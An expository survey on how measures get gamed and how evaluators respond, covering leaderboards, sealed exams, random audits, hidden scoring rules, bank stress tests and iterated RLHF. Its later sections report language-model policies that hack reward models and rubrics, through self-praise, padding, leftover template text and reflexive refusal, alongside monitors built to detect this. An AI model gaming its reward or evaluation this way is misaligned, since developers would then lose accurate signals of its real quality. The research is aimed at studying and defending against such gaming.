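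Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a model that suits voters' tastes better than their needs. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customized for human preference. When the study by Singh and colleagues came out, Arena's operators defended private testing, according to The Decoder, as "a positive thing" if it helps models to suit millions of people's preferences. Arena and its critics thus disagree partly about the goal. Choosing the most popular variant is progress if the goal is to please Arena's voters, but it is optimization of a proxy if their votes stand in for something broader, such as correct and useful answers.

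Under its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, but it has changed how it reports the results. If developers release a variant, its rating is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it publishes the score whatever the result.

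Arena also shares conversations from these trials with the developers. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, instead of none, raised its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

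### Sealed exams and their keepers

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional exam that would prevent both memorization and selective reporting:

1. Organizers announce the rules and limits but keep the tasks secret, including what types of task there will be.
2. They lock the tasks and publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file.
3. Developers submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the task committee sees a task.
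4. Organizers run all the models with the same software.
5. They publish the scores, and then the tasks and code.

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. If the organizers later changed even one task, the published file would no longer match the fingerprint. Developers can still try many variants on other tests, but they can attempt this one only once.

Nobody has yet run such an exam, and Cruz and Aji list several weaknesses. With only a few surprise tasks, some models may do better by luck, and a mistake in the shared software would affect every entrant. Organizers can run a model themselves only if its developer hands it over. Otherwise they have to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust that the developer is running the promised version. Cruz and Aji would report those results separately, as less certain.

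Exposure through the developer's servers matters less for a one-off exam, whose organizers publish the tasks afterwards anyway, than for a private test that stays in use for years. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), benchmarks commonly have a public part for quick experiments and a private part with restricted access. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its whole test set private and publishes only a leaderboard and some sample questions.

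Outsiders can't check a hidden test for wrong answers or unfair questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and suggests publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not train on. The organizers would release the internal numbers that a model computes while reading a question, instead of the question's text. These numbers would need to be translated for other models. The scheme fails if someone can recover the text, perhaps by loading the numbers into a model and asking it to repeat the question. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* mentions another option, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data and so could keep the test set hidden during the evaluation.

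Until such methods are practical, people have to trust whoever keeps the test, and the keeper may have a stake in the result. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is building its own non-public tests, and notes that dropping a shared benchmark could also be strategic if leaked questions had made rivals look better. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, cite Scale AI, which ranks models from companies that are also its customers.

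Even an honest company that keeps a hidden test may favour its customers, because the same experts can write training data and judge the results. Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stood in for two such companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new prompts. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which judge was biased, and Bansal and Maini saw no such effect in Scale AI's rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their business ties and that different organizations do the training and the testing.

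## Unpredictable measurement: random audits, inspections and undisclosed scoring rules

Evaluators return to hospitals, factories and banks year after year, whereas a sealed exam takes place once. They can visit on random days, so that a factory knows what the inspector measures but not when. They can check a random part of the work, such as 20 of a town's 500 contracts. Or they can keep a fixed scoring rule secret, so that people don't know how much each result counts.

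Random inspections stay unpredictable for longer than undisclosed scoring rules. Each inspection is a fresh random draw, so the hundredth is as hard to predict as the first, even if the evaluator publishes the odds. An undisclosed rule stays the same from one evaluation to the next, so people can gradually work it out from who gets rewarded.

### Preparing for everything or for nothing

Unpredictability can also backfire. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the problem of deterring speeding drivers to ask whether schools should announce what a test will cover. Suppose a teacher will test one topic in five, and a student who hasn't prepared that topic loses 10. If the teacher keeps the topic secret, the expected loss from skipping any one topic is 10/5 = 2. If the teacher announces it, the student loses 10 by skipping that topic and nothing by skipping the others.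 A student who would need more than 2 but less than 10 in effort to prepare each topic therefore prepares nothing when the topic is secret, but prepares the tested topic when it is announced. Secrecy leads to more preparation only when the effort per topic is below 2, because the student then prepares all five topics instead of one.

| Cost of preparing a topic | Secret topic | Announced topic |
|---|---|---|
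| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

When the test's contents are kept secret, a student who learns easily studies five topics, while one who struggles studies none. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the task difficult, which for struggling students means announcing exactly what the test requires.

In a mixed class, secrecy produces more total preparation than announcing the topic if more than a fifth of the students learn easily, though all of it comes from those students. A shortlist can do better than either. If the teacher announces that the topic will be one of three, the expected penalty for skipping a listed topic is about 3.3, so both kinds of student prepare all three. Full secrecy produces more preparation than that only if over 60% of the class learns easily. The teacher could also keep all five topics possible and either raise the penalty above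 15 or test two topics instead of one, though testing two would mean more marking.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that occasional bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for a police force with limited resources, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data. Suppose drivers slow down only if the chance of a check is above 20%, and the police have enough officers to check 10% of drivers. Spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. Checking 25% of drivers on two days out of five takes the same number of officers and deters speeding on those two days. The police can choose the days at random, but drivers must know when a crackdown is on for it to deter them.

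### Surprise visits and fixed schedules

The same arithmetic applies to the timing of inspections, with days in place of topics. Suppose a factory works five days a week, and an inspector who finds its filters switched off imposes a fine of 10. The inspector can announce the day of a weekly visit, make one surprise visit a week, or decide at random each morning, with a one-in-five chance of visiting. The table gives the average number of days a week on which the factory runs its filters.

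| Daily cost of running the filters | Announced weekly visit | One surprise visit a week | Fresh draw every morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

A weekly surprise visit has limited effect when filters are cheap to run, because the factory can switch them off once the inspector has left. To keep the factory clean all week, the inspector must sometimes come back the next day. When the filters are expensive, the weekly visit has a small advantage, because if nobody has come by the third morning, the chance of a visit that day has risen to a third and running the filters becomes worthwhile.

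Many monitors used to enforce the US Clean Air Act sample the air only on certain days, following a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared satellite measurements from monitored and unmonitored days and found dirtier air on the unmonitored ones. Local governments issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so they may have helped coordinate the reductions in pollution. Satellite readings are only a proxy for ground-level pollution, but nobody faced a penalty based on them, so there was little reason to game them.

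Zou's comparison shows that people responded to the schedule, but not that a random schedule would have given cleaner air every day. If cleaning up is expensive and the penalty is small, polluters might respond to random monitoring by not cleaning up at all, like the factory in the table's last cell.

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compared predictable and unpredictable inspections in Chile, which bans the sale of hake for part of the year to let stocks recover. They randomly varied how predictable and how frequent inspectors' visits to fish markets were, then sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Predictable inspections were less effective. Very frequent inspections were also less effective, because vendors who saw inspectors more often learned faster how to get around them, for instance by keeping the illegal fish out of sight. Random timing can't prevent this kind of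 learning, because a vendor who hides the fish well no longer needs to know when the inspector is coming. Informing consumers about the ban was almost as cost-effective as the inspections.

### What audits of officials and factories have tested

Most field experiments on audits have varied how likely or how honest an audit is, not how predictable it is. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He had officials tell a randomly chosen group of villages in advance that government auditors would definitely examine the project, while the others faced the usual small chance of an audit. To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, worked out what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the villages' accounts.

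Less money went missing in the villages that expected an audit. However, more relatives of local officials got jobs on these projects, so some of the favouritism may have shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to question. Because the announcement made the audits certain, the experiment supports more audits but can't show that surprise adds anything. In Lazear's terms, the announcement raised the expected penalty for stealing above the gain for some officials who had been willing to risk an unlikely audit.

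Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Some were chosen more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found less corruption in the previously audited municipalities, which the study attributes mainly to officials' greater fear of legal consequences. The comparison is strong because earlier audits were assigned by chance. But all the municipalities were subject to the same lottery, so the comparison measures the effect of having been audited and leaves out any deterrent effect of the lottery itself.

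An audit also fails if the auditor has a reason to please the firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system on randomly selected plants. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning. Later, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance became much less common, and the plants reduced their emissions.

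The experiment changed all these features together, so it doesn't show how much the random re-checks contributed. But a regulator who can't afford to measure every chimney twice can make every auditor measure carefully by re-checking a few chimneys at random, if the penalty is large enough for so few re-checks to matter.

### Hiding the weights

An evaluator with several measures can discourage people from concentrating on the easiest by keeping them unsure how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of the syllabus would come up. Bevan and Hood, whose work on English hospital targets appears earlier, also called for more randomness in assessment.

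Ederer and colleagues extend the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom. In their version, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which task is easier for them. Ederer and colleagues prove that paying a known, fixed rate for results on each task cannot get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks. This holds even if the employer offers a menu of such schemes. They propose instead that the employer publish two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and commit to picking between them at random. The worker has to decide how to divide their time before knowing which formula will apply.

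Suppose a worker has 10 hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the easier task and 1 unit an hour on the other. With a known rate of £20 per unit on both tasks, the worker spends all 10 hours on the easier one and earns £220. Under the coin toss, one task pays £30 per unit and the other £10. The second row shows how a cautious worker, for whom each doubling of pay is worth the same, would respond.

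| Pay rule | Worker | Hours on the easier task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 for both tasks | Either | 10 | £220 |
| Coin toss, £30 and £10 | Cautious | 5.7 | £232 or £191 |
| Coin toss, £30 and £10 | Indifferent to risk | 10 | £330 or £110 |

The cautious worker splits the time fairly evenly to avoid a bad outcome, and does so more evenly as the rates become more unequal. With rates of £25 and £15, the worker would still spend 8.7 hours on the easier task, but with £39 and £1, only 5.0. The coin toss doesn't change how a risk-neutral worker splits the time, and only makes the pay erratic.

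The cautious worker is worse off under the coin toss. An equal chance of £232 or £191 is worth about as much to this worker as a certain £210, compared with £220 under the known rates. Most of the loss comes from doing more of the harder task, and the rest from the risk. If the worker could leave for another job, the employer would have to make up the difference.

Ederer and colleagues find that known rates are better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough to justify the extra pay. The coin toss can do better than any scheme with known rates when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the measures are accurate. It therefore suits a hospital regulator who needs both short waits and safe care better than an employer who would be content with either of two products, but only if hospital managers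 fear a bad rating.

An undisclosed rule has a similar effect only while people remain unsure about it. Ederer and colleagues cite the *U.S. News* law-school rankings, which used published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. In 2010, *U.S. News* signalled that it would no longer disclose all the important details. Google also became less open about its search algorithm after retailers manipulated their rankings.

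### A disclosed rule that expects manipulation

Designers can also make a rule public if they allow for how people will respond to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers paid them according to rules that inferred personal characteristics from this behaviour. Digital lenders use similar data to decide who gets a loan. The researchers showed only some participants how the rules worked.

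The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. They then built a rule that accounted for this difficulty and compared it with one produced by ordinary machine learning. The ordinary rule became less accurate when it was disclosed, because people changed the behaviour it rewarded. Among people who had seen the rules, the one designed to withstand manipulation worked better.

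A small example shows why such a rule gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake. Suppose a habit earns w points per unit, and shifting it by x units takes effort equivalent to c·x²/2 points. A person shifts it by w/c units, beyond which the extra effort would outweigh the extra points, and the score rises by w²/c. The evaluator could subtract this gain if it were the same for everyone, but it depends on c. With w = 2, a person with c = 1 gains 4 points and a person with c = 4 gains only 1, so the first has an unearned lead of 3 points. Halving the weight cuts this lead to 0.75 points. It also halves the useful information that the habit contributes, so a designer who could rely on secrecy would keep the higher weight.

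The method requires the designers to know how hard each behavior is to fake, and this can change. An app that automatically makes calls or sends messages could suddenly make it easy to fake a habit that was hard to fake before, and the designers would then have to measure the difficulty again.

### Fairness and learning

People who lose money or a licence because of a score usually want to know why, and often have a legal right to find out. Random selection is easier to defend than a secret rule, because the evaluator can publish the odds, hold the draw in public and explain every penalty afterwards. A factory that fails a surprise inspection can see the reading and dispute it, whereas a loan applicant rejected by an undisclosed formula can't check it for mistakes.

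Manheim warns that secrecy also creates a new way for a measure to fail if participants can induce the officials who run it to cheat, or if those officials are themselves judged on the results. An inspector could, for example, sell the inspection schedule to the factories on it. Choosing factories at random each morning means there is no schedule to leak until that day, but somebody still has to carry out the draw honestly.

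Inspections can also teach people how to improve, but only if they know what the inspector found. Reporting the findings after a random check reveals little about where the next one will fall. If a scoring formula is secret, people who see only their total can learn that they did badly but not what to change, and a report detailed enough to be useful gives away part of the formula. Manheim adds that secrecy can be useful when the aim is to measure performance rather than motivate it, especially if participants don't need to see the results.

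### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

In the United States, a long dispute over how much to disclose about bank stress tests has ended mostly in favour of openness. In these tests, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates each year how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the result helps to determine how much capital the bank must hold. The scoring rule is the set of models that turn the recession scenario into losses, and for years the Federal Reserve kept much of it undisclosed.

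According to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve's stress test violated due process and rulemaking law. The Federal Reserve agreed the following May to disclose its models, and the parties paused the case. In October 2025 its board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models and inviting comments on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told the board that the program had lacked transparency and any meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that disclosure would also improve the models by bringing in feedback. This is an advantage over secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to find a model's mistakes.

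Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the exercise and that it would become rigid and offer "illusory comfort in the resilience of the system". Some evidence supports his concern about gaming. Large US banks bought riskier securities after regulators settled the details of a leverage limit that ignored risk. With public models, a bank can look for assets that the models treat as safer than they are.

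Disclosing the models doesn't require disclosing the scenario early. If the Federal Reserve recorded what each bank owned and then chose a scenario at random from a wide range, banks could check the scoring rule but couldn't prepare for one particular recession. They could still exploit model errors that appear in every scenario. The reform, however, invites comments on the scenarios as well as the models, which moves it towards announcing the topic. Lazear's argument for announcing the topic is about struggling students, and large banks have little in common with them.

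Public consultation also takes time. In February 2026 the board left banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this an example of the stagnation he had warned about, because the buffers would reflect outdated risks. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the June test then produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since a 2020 reform of the tests. This isn't evidence of gaming, because safer banks, a milder scenario or changes to the models could also have caused it, and banks had less to gain from a good result while the buffers were frozen.

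The board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1. According to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of a market shock, and the larger loss will count, a cautious way to combine two proxies. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results.

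The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years of results would halve the swings by itself if the results varied only through independent noise. The yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier, so it is typically half as large as the yearly change in single results. But averaging delays the response to real changes. If a bank's risks grow enough to raise its result from 4% to 6%, the average will be only 5% in the first year.

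Barr repeated that the reform would weaken the test and the banks' resilience, while banking groups said that it would make the test more accurate and help banks to plan. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, wants to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr had proposed a similar separation of the test from capital requirements in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then gain less from a flattering result, but supervisors would need another way to set the requirements, and banks could object that supervisors' judgment was even harder to predict than an undisclosed model.

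## Updating the proxy while a system is being trained

The Federal Reserve revises its stress test once a year, and the makers of a public benchmark may take longer to replace it. A developer who is training a model can correct the proxy every week, or even at every training step. With a reward model, the loop works like this:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Draw new answers from the trained policy.
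3. Have people compare these answers.
4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and start again.

Aouad and colleagues found that collecting more comparisons of the same kind raises the peak of the true score very slowly. The loop collects a different kind of comparison, one that covers the answers the optimizer has found.

Suppose people like answers of about 200 words best, and the first policy writes about 100. The longer of two such answers usually wins, so the reward model learns to reward length, and training pushes the policy to 400 words. When people compare the 400-word answers, the shorter one usually wins. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons can learn that the best length lies in between. If the developer discards the first set, the reward model learns only that shorter is better, and training may push the next policy down to ten words.

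The loop can't correct mistakes that the judges themselves make, such as preferring padded answers. A stronger automatic grader doesn't necessarily solve this, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Each round also needs new labels, which is why *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

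### What regular updates can guarantee

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several qualities but can put only some of them into the proxy. In its example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention is limited, the sum of the quantities' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

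Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the true value rises to 20, when all four qualities are at 5. It then falls to about 14 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

The fall ends there only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, for example because each further increase in a quality adds less value and takes more resources. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough.

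If the designer can replace the proxy at regular intervals, the system can be guaranteed to keep improving the true value, provided that:

- the proxy always contains the qualities that currently add the most true value per unit of resources
- the system reduces an omitted quality only when this helps a quality in the proxy
- the system changes the world slowly compared with the time the designer needs to react

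Without the second condition, the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The designer must also remain able to change the proxy.

The guarantee can stop applying before the system reaches the best outcome. If the proxy can include only two qualities, the guarantee ends when the three most valuable ones are tied. A website with three qualities at 4 and the fourth at 7.2 would be stuck at 19.2. To reach 20, the system would also have to leave every omitted quality unchanged. The designer could then put the most and least valuable qualities into the proxy and let the system trade one for the other.

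The designer must also know how much each quality currently matters, which is a harder requirement to meet. These qualities include well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left out of the proxy because it is so hard to measure. Updating therefore lets a designer use an incomplete proxy between checks, but someone still has to assess the whole goal at each check.

Small errors in a proxy can matter as much as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the true reward comes from reaching a goal that takes a long time to reach again after each visit. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of that reward for being in a state that helps the system reach the goal. A system that maximizes its average proxy reward stays in that state permanently.

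### When retraining settles down

Each new proxy also changes the behaviour that the next one is trained on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this problem for predictions that affect what they predict. For instance, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to cause another half point of defaults. The bank's first model predicts 4%, so 6% default. The retrained model predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next two rounds of retraining lead to default rates of 7.5% and 7.75%, and the rate approaches 8%, where the prediction matches the outcome. If each point of predicted risk caused 1.2 points of defaults instead, the predictions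 would keep rising.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The training error must have one clear minimum, with the error curving upwards by at least some amount γ in every direction. Its slope must change smoothly with the model and the data, at a rate of at most β. And the data must react weakly to the model. If ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, the requirement is

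ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, using squared error, this factor is 0.5, because each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of defaults. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the reaction can be twice as strong if only half of the data react to the model, although outside changes may then keep moving the stable point.

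If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The retrained models' predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model can still lead to bad outcomes. The bank ends up with accurate predictions but twice as many defaults as at the lowest interest rate. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the most accurate one if the data react only weakly to the model and the error isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. But a stable model can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where retraining converges to the model with the largest error on the data it produces.

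The training error of a large neural network doesn't have one clear minimum, so developers of language models have to rely on experiments, rather than the theorem, to learn whether their own loop will settle.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data on such good answers. So they had people talk to the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new models on the combined data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 also worked in weekly rounds and kept using their early data throughout.

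To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons came entirely from early models. The other came in equal parts from early models, from answers selected by a reward model, and from policies trained in the weekly rounds. Human evaluators clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

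Predicting people's choices got harder as the answers improved. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but only 67% of those from the weekly rounds. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves less variety to learn from. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting data from several versions of the policy at once.

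For harmlessness, new data of the same kind wouldn't have been enough. Bai and colleagues had asked people to pick the more harmful of two answers, to explore how the model fails. From these choices the reward model learned what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, so the policy could score well simply by refusing. They planned to ask people to pick the best answer instead, which would change the question people are asked as well as the answers they see.

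### Four rounds against a gold model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the loop four times and tracked the true, or "gold", score. A larger reward model supplied both that score and the labels, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

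The gap between proxy and gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at such distances, however the researchers combined the data. This was also true when the reward model was trained only on the newest batch of comparisons. That batch was no larger than the first, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

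Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compared three design choices:

- **Data.** Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest batch, or a sample of constant size from all of them, was clearly better than a single round but not as good as pooling. Pooling takes more computing, since four rounds involve training on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches in total instead of four.
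- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or parameters of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, an average or minimum of the scores came close to pooling the data.
- **Starting point.** It was safest to restart each round from the original policy. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

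The last result means that a better proxy doesn't necessarily repair a policy damaged by training on a worse one. The policy's answers had lost so much variety that the new reward model had little to select from. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, using the same judge for training and evaluation made this a favourable test.

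### Rewriting rubrics during training

A fixed rubric can miss habits that appear only during training. For example, a policy may learn to praise its own answer with a remark such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader gives it credit. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the previous step's policy. The language model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, merges duplicates and keeps about eight. The paper's analysis shows that the total weight of the criteria still missing sets an upper limit on the error in a training step.

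They trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers, and accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. For GPQA Diamond, they trained separate policies on expert rubrics.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
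| Updated, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Updated, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Updating raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 8 points over the fixed rubric, but by only 2 to 4 points after adjustment for length. The fixed rubric's 16-point gain disappeared under that adjustment. Rewriting the rubric thus seems to have produced some real improvement without removing the preference for longer answers. The gains on GPQA are less than two points and could be due to chance.

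More recent methods differ mainly in what triggers a revision. In *EvoRS* (2026), an AI agent inspects the policy's answers and rewrites the reward system. During training on creative writing, it found that answers containing word-count tags and leftover template text were earning high rewards, so it introduced a penalty at step 15 and adjusted it at step 20. In role-play, scores within a group differed by only about 0.01, too little to separate good continuations from bad ones, so the agent added a missing criterion. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to improving the rubric when rewards have stayed saturated for a while, rather than on a fixed schedule.

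If a language model writes the criteria and another applies them, the rubric could drift away from what people originally wanted. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against this by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving the requirements of the initial rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026), by contrast, argues that a policy and a rubric writer can improve each other without outside supervision. That may keep the rewards informative, but, as Afrin and Shihab proved, scores alone still can't reveal an error that all the models share.

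### How soon a policy finds a flaw

How often a proxy needs updating depends on how quickly the policy exploits its flaws. In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when this begins, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the proxy. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

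They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with one flaw at a time. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
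| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, the policy found a flaw sooner if the feature involved tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. In two other runs, the policy hadn't exploited the flaw by the end of training.

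Checking therefore remains useful even when no exploitation appears early in training. Self-praise appeared last in both tasks and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy that learned it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw. Once exploitation began, the frequency of the exploited feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the policy managed to produce only 66% of the time even when told to use it.

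In these runs, revising the proxy every few hundred steps would often have been too late, while revising it at every step would have wasted effort for long stretches. The step counts won't apply directly to other models or training settings, and the onset came earlier with a larger bonus.

A developer could instead update the proxy when a monitor raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs without access to the two judges' separate scores. Its better version placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the format run, it was 82 steps late, though the onset there was gradual and could reasonably be placed anywhere between steps 301 and 443. The agent had the complete logs and only one planted flaw to find in each, so the test doesn't show how early it would notice a problem during training.

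## Replacing benchmarks and official tests as they wear out

Users of a public benchmark or official test want to compare scores from year to year, so its organizers can't revise it as freely as a developer can retrain a private reward model. What they should change depends on how the test has worn out.

A teacher's weekly spelling test can stop being informative for several reasons. If pupils have memorized a leaked word list, she can draw other words of the same difficulty. If they spell every word correctly, she can choose harder words. If they spell well but write no better than before, she can have them write a letter instead. None of these changes can replace the others. New words of the same difficulty won't distinguish between pupils who can spell them all, harder words can also leak, and a letter takes longer to mark and gives little evidence of whether spelling has improved since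 last year.

### Benchmarks with fresh items

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark that draws its questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, scientific abstracts and datasets. They planned to replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions every month, so the whole set would turn over in about six months. They also keep each month's new questions private for a month before publishing them. If the oldest questions were always replaced first, about two thirds of the questions would be new to a model whose training data ended three months before the evaluation.

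White and colleagues replace the easiest tasks as well as the oldest, so LiveBench also gets harder. It has grown from 18 tasks in six categories to 21 datasets in seven, according to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). To keep the work manageable, the organizers limit the leaderboard to about 50 models, each of which must answer about 200 new questions a month.

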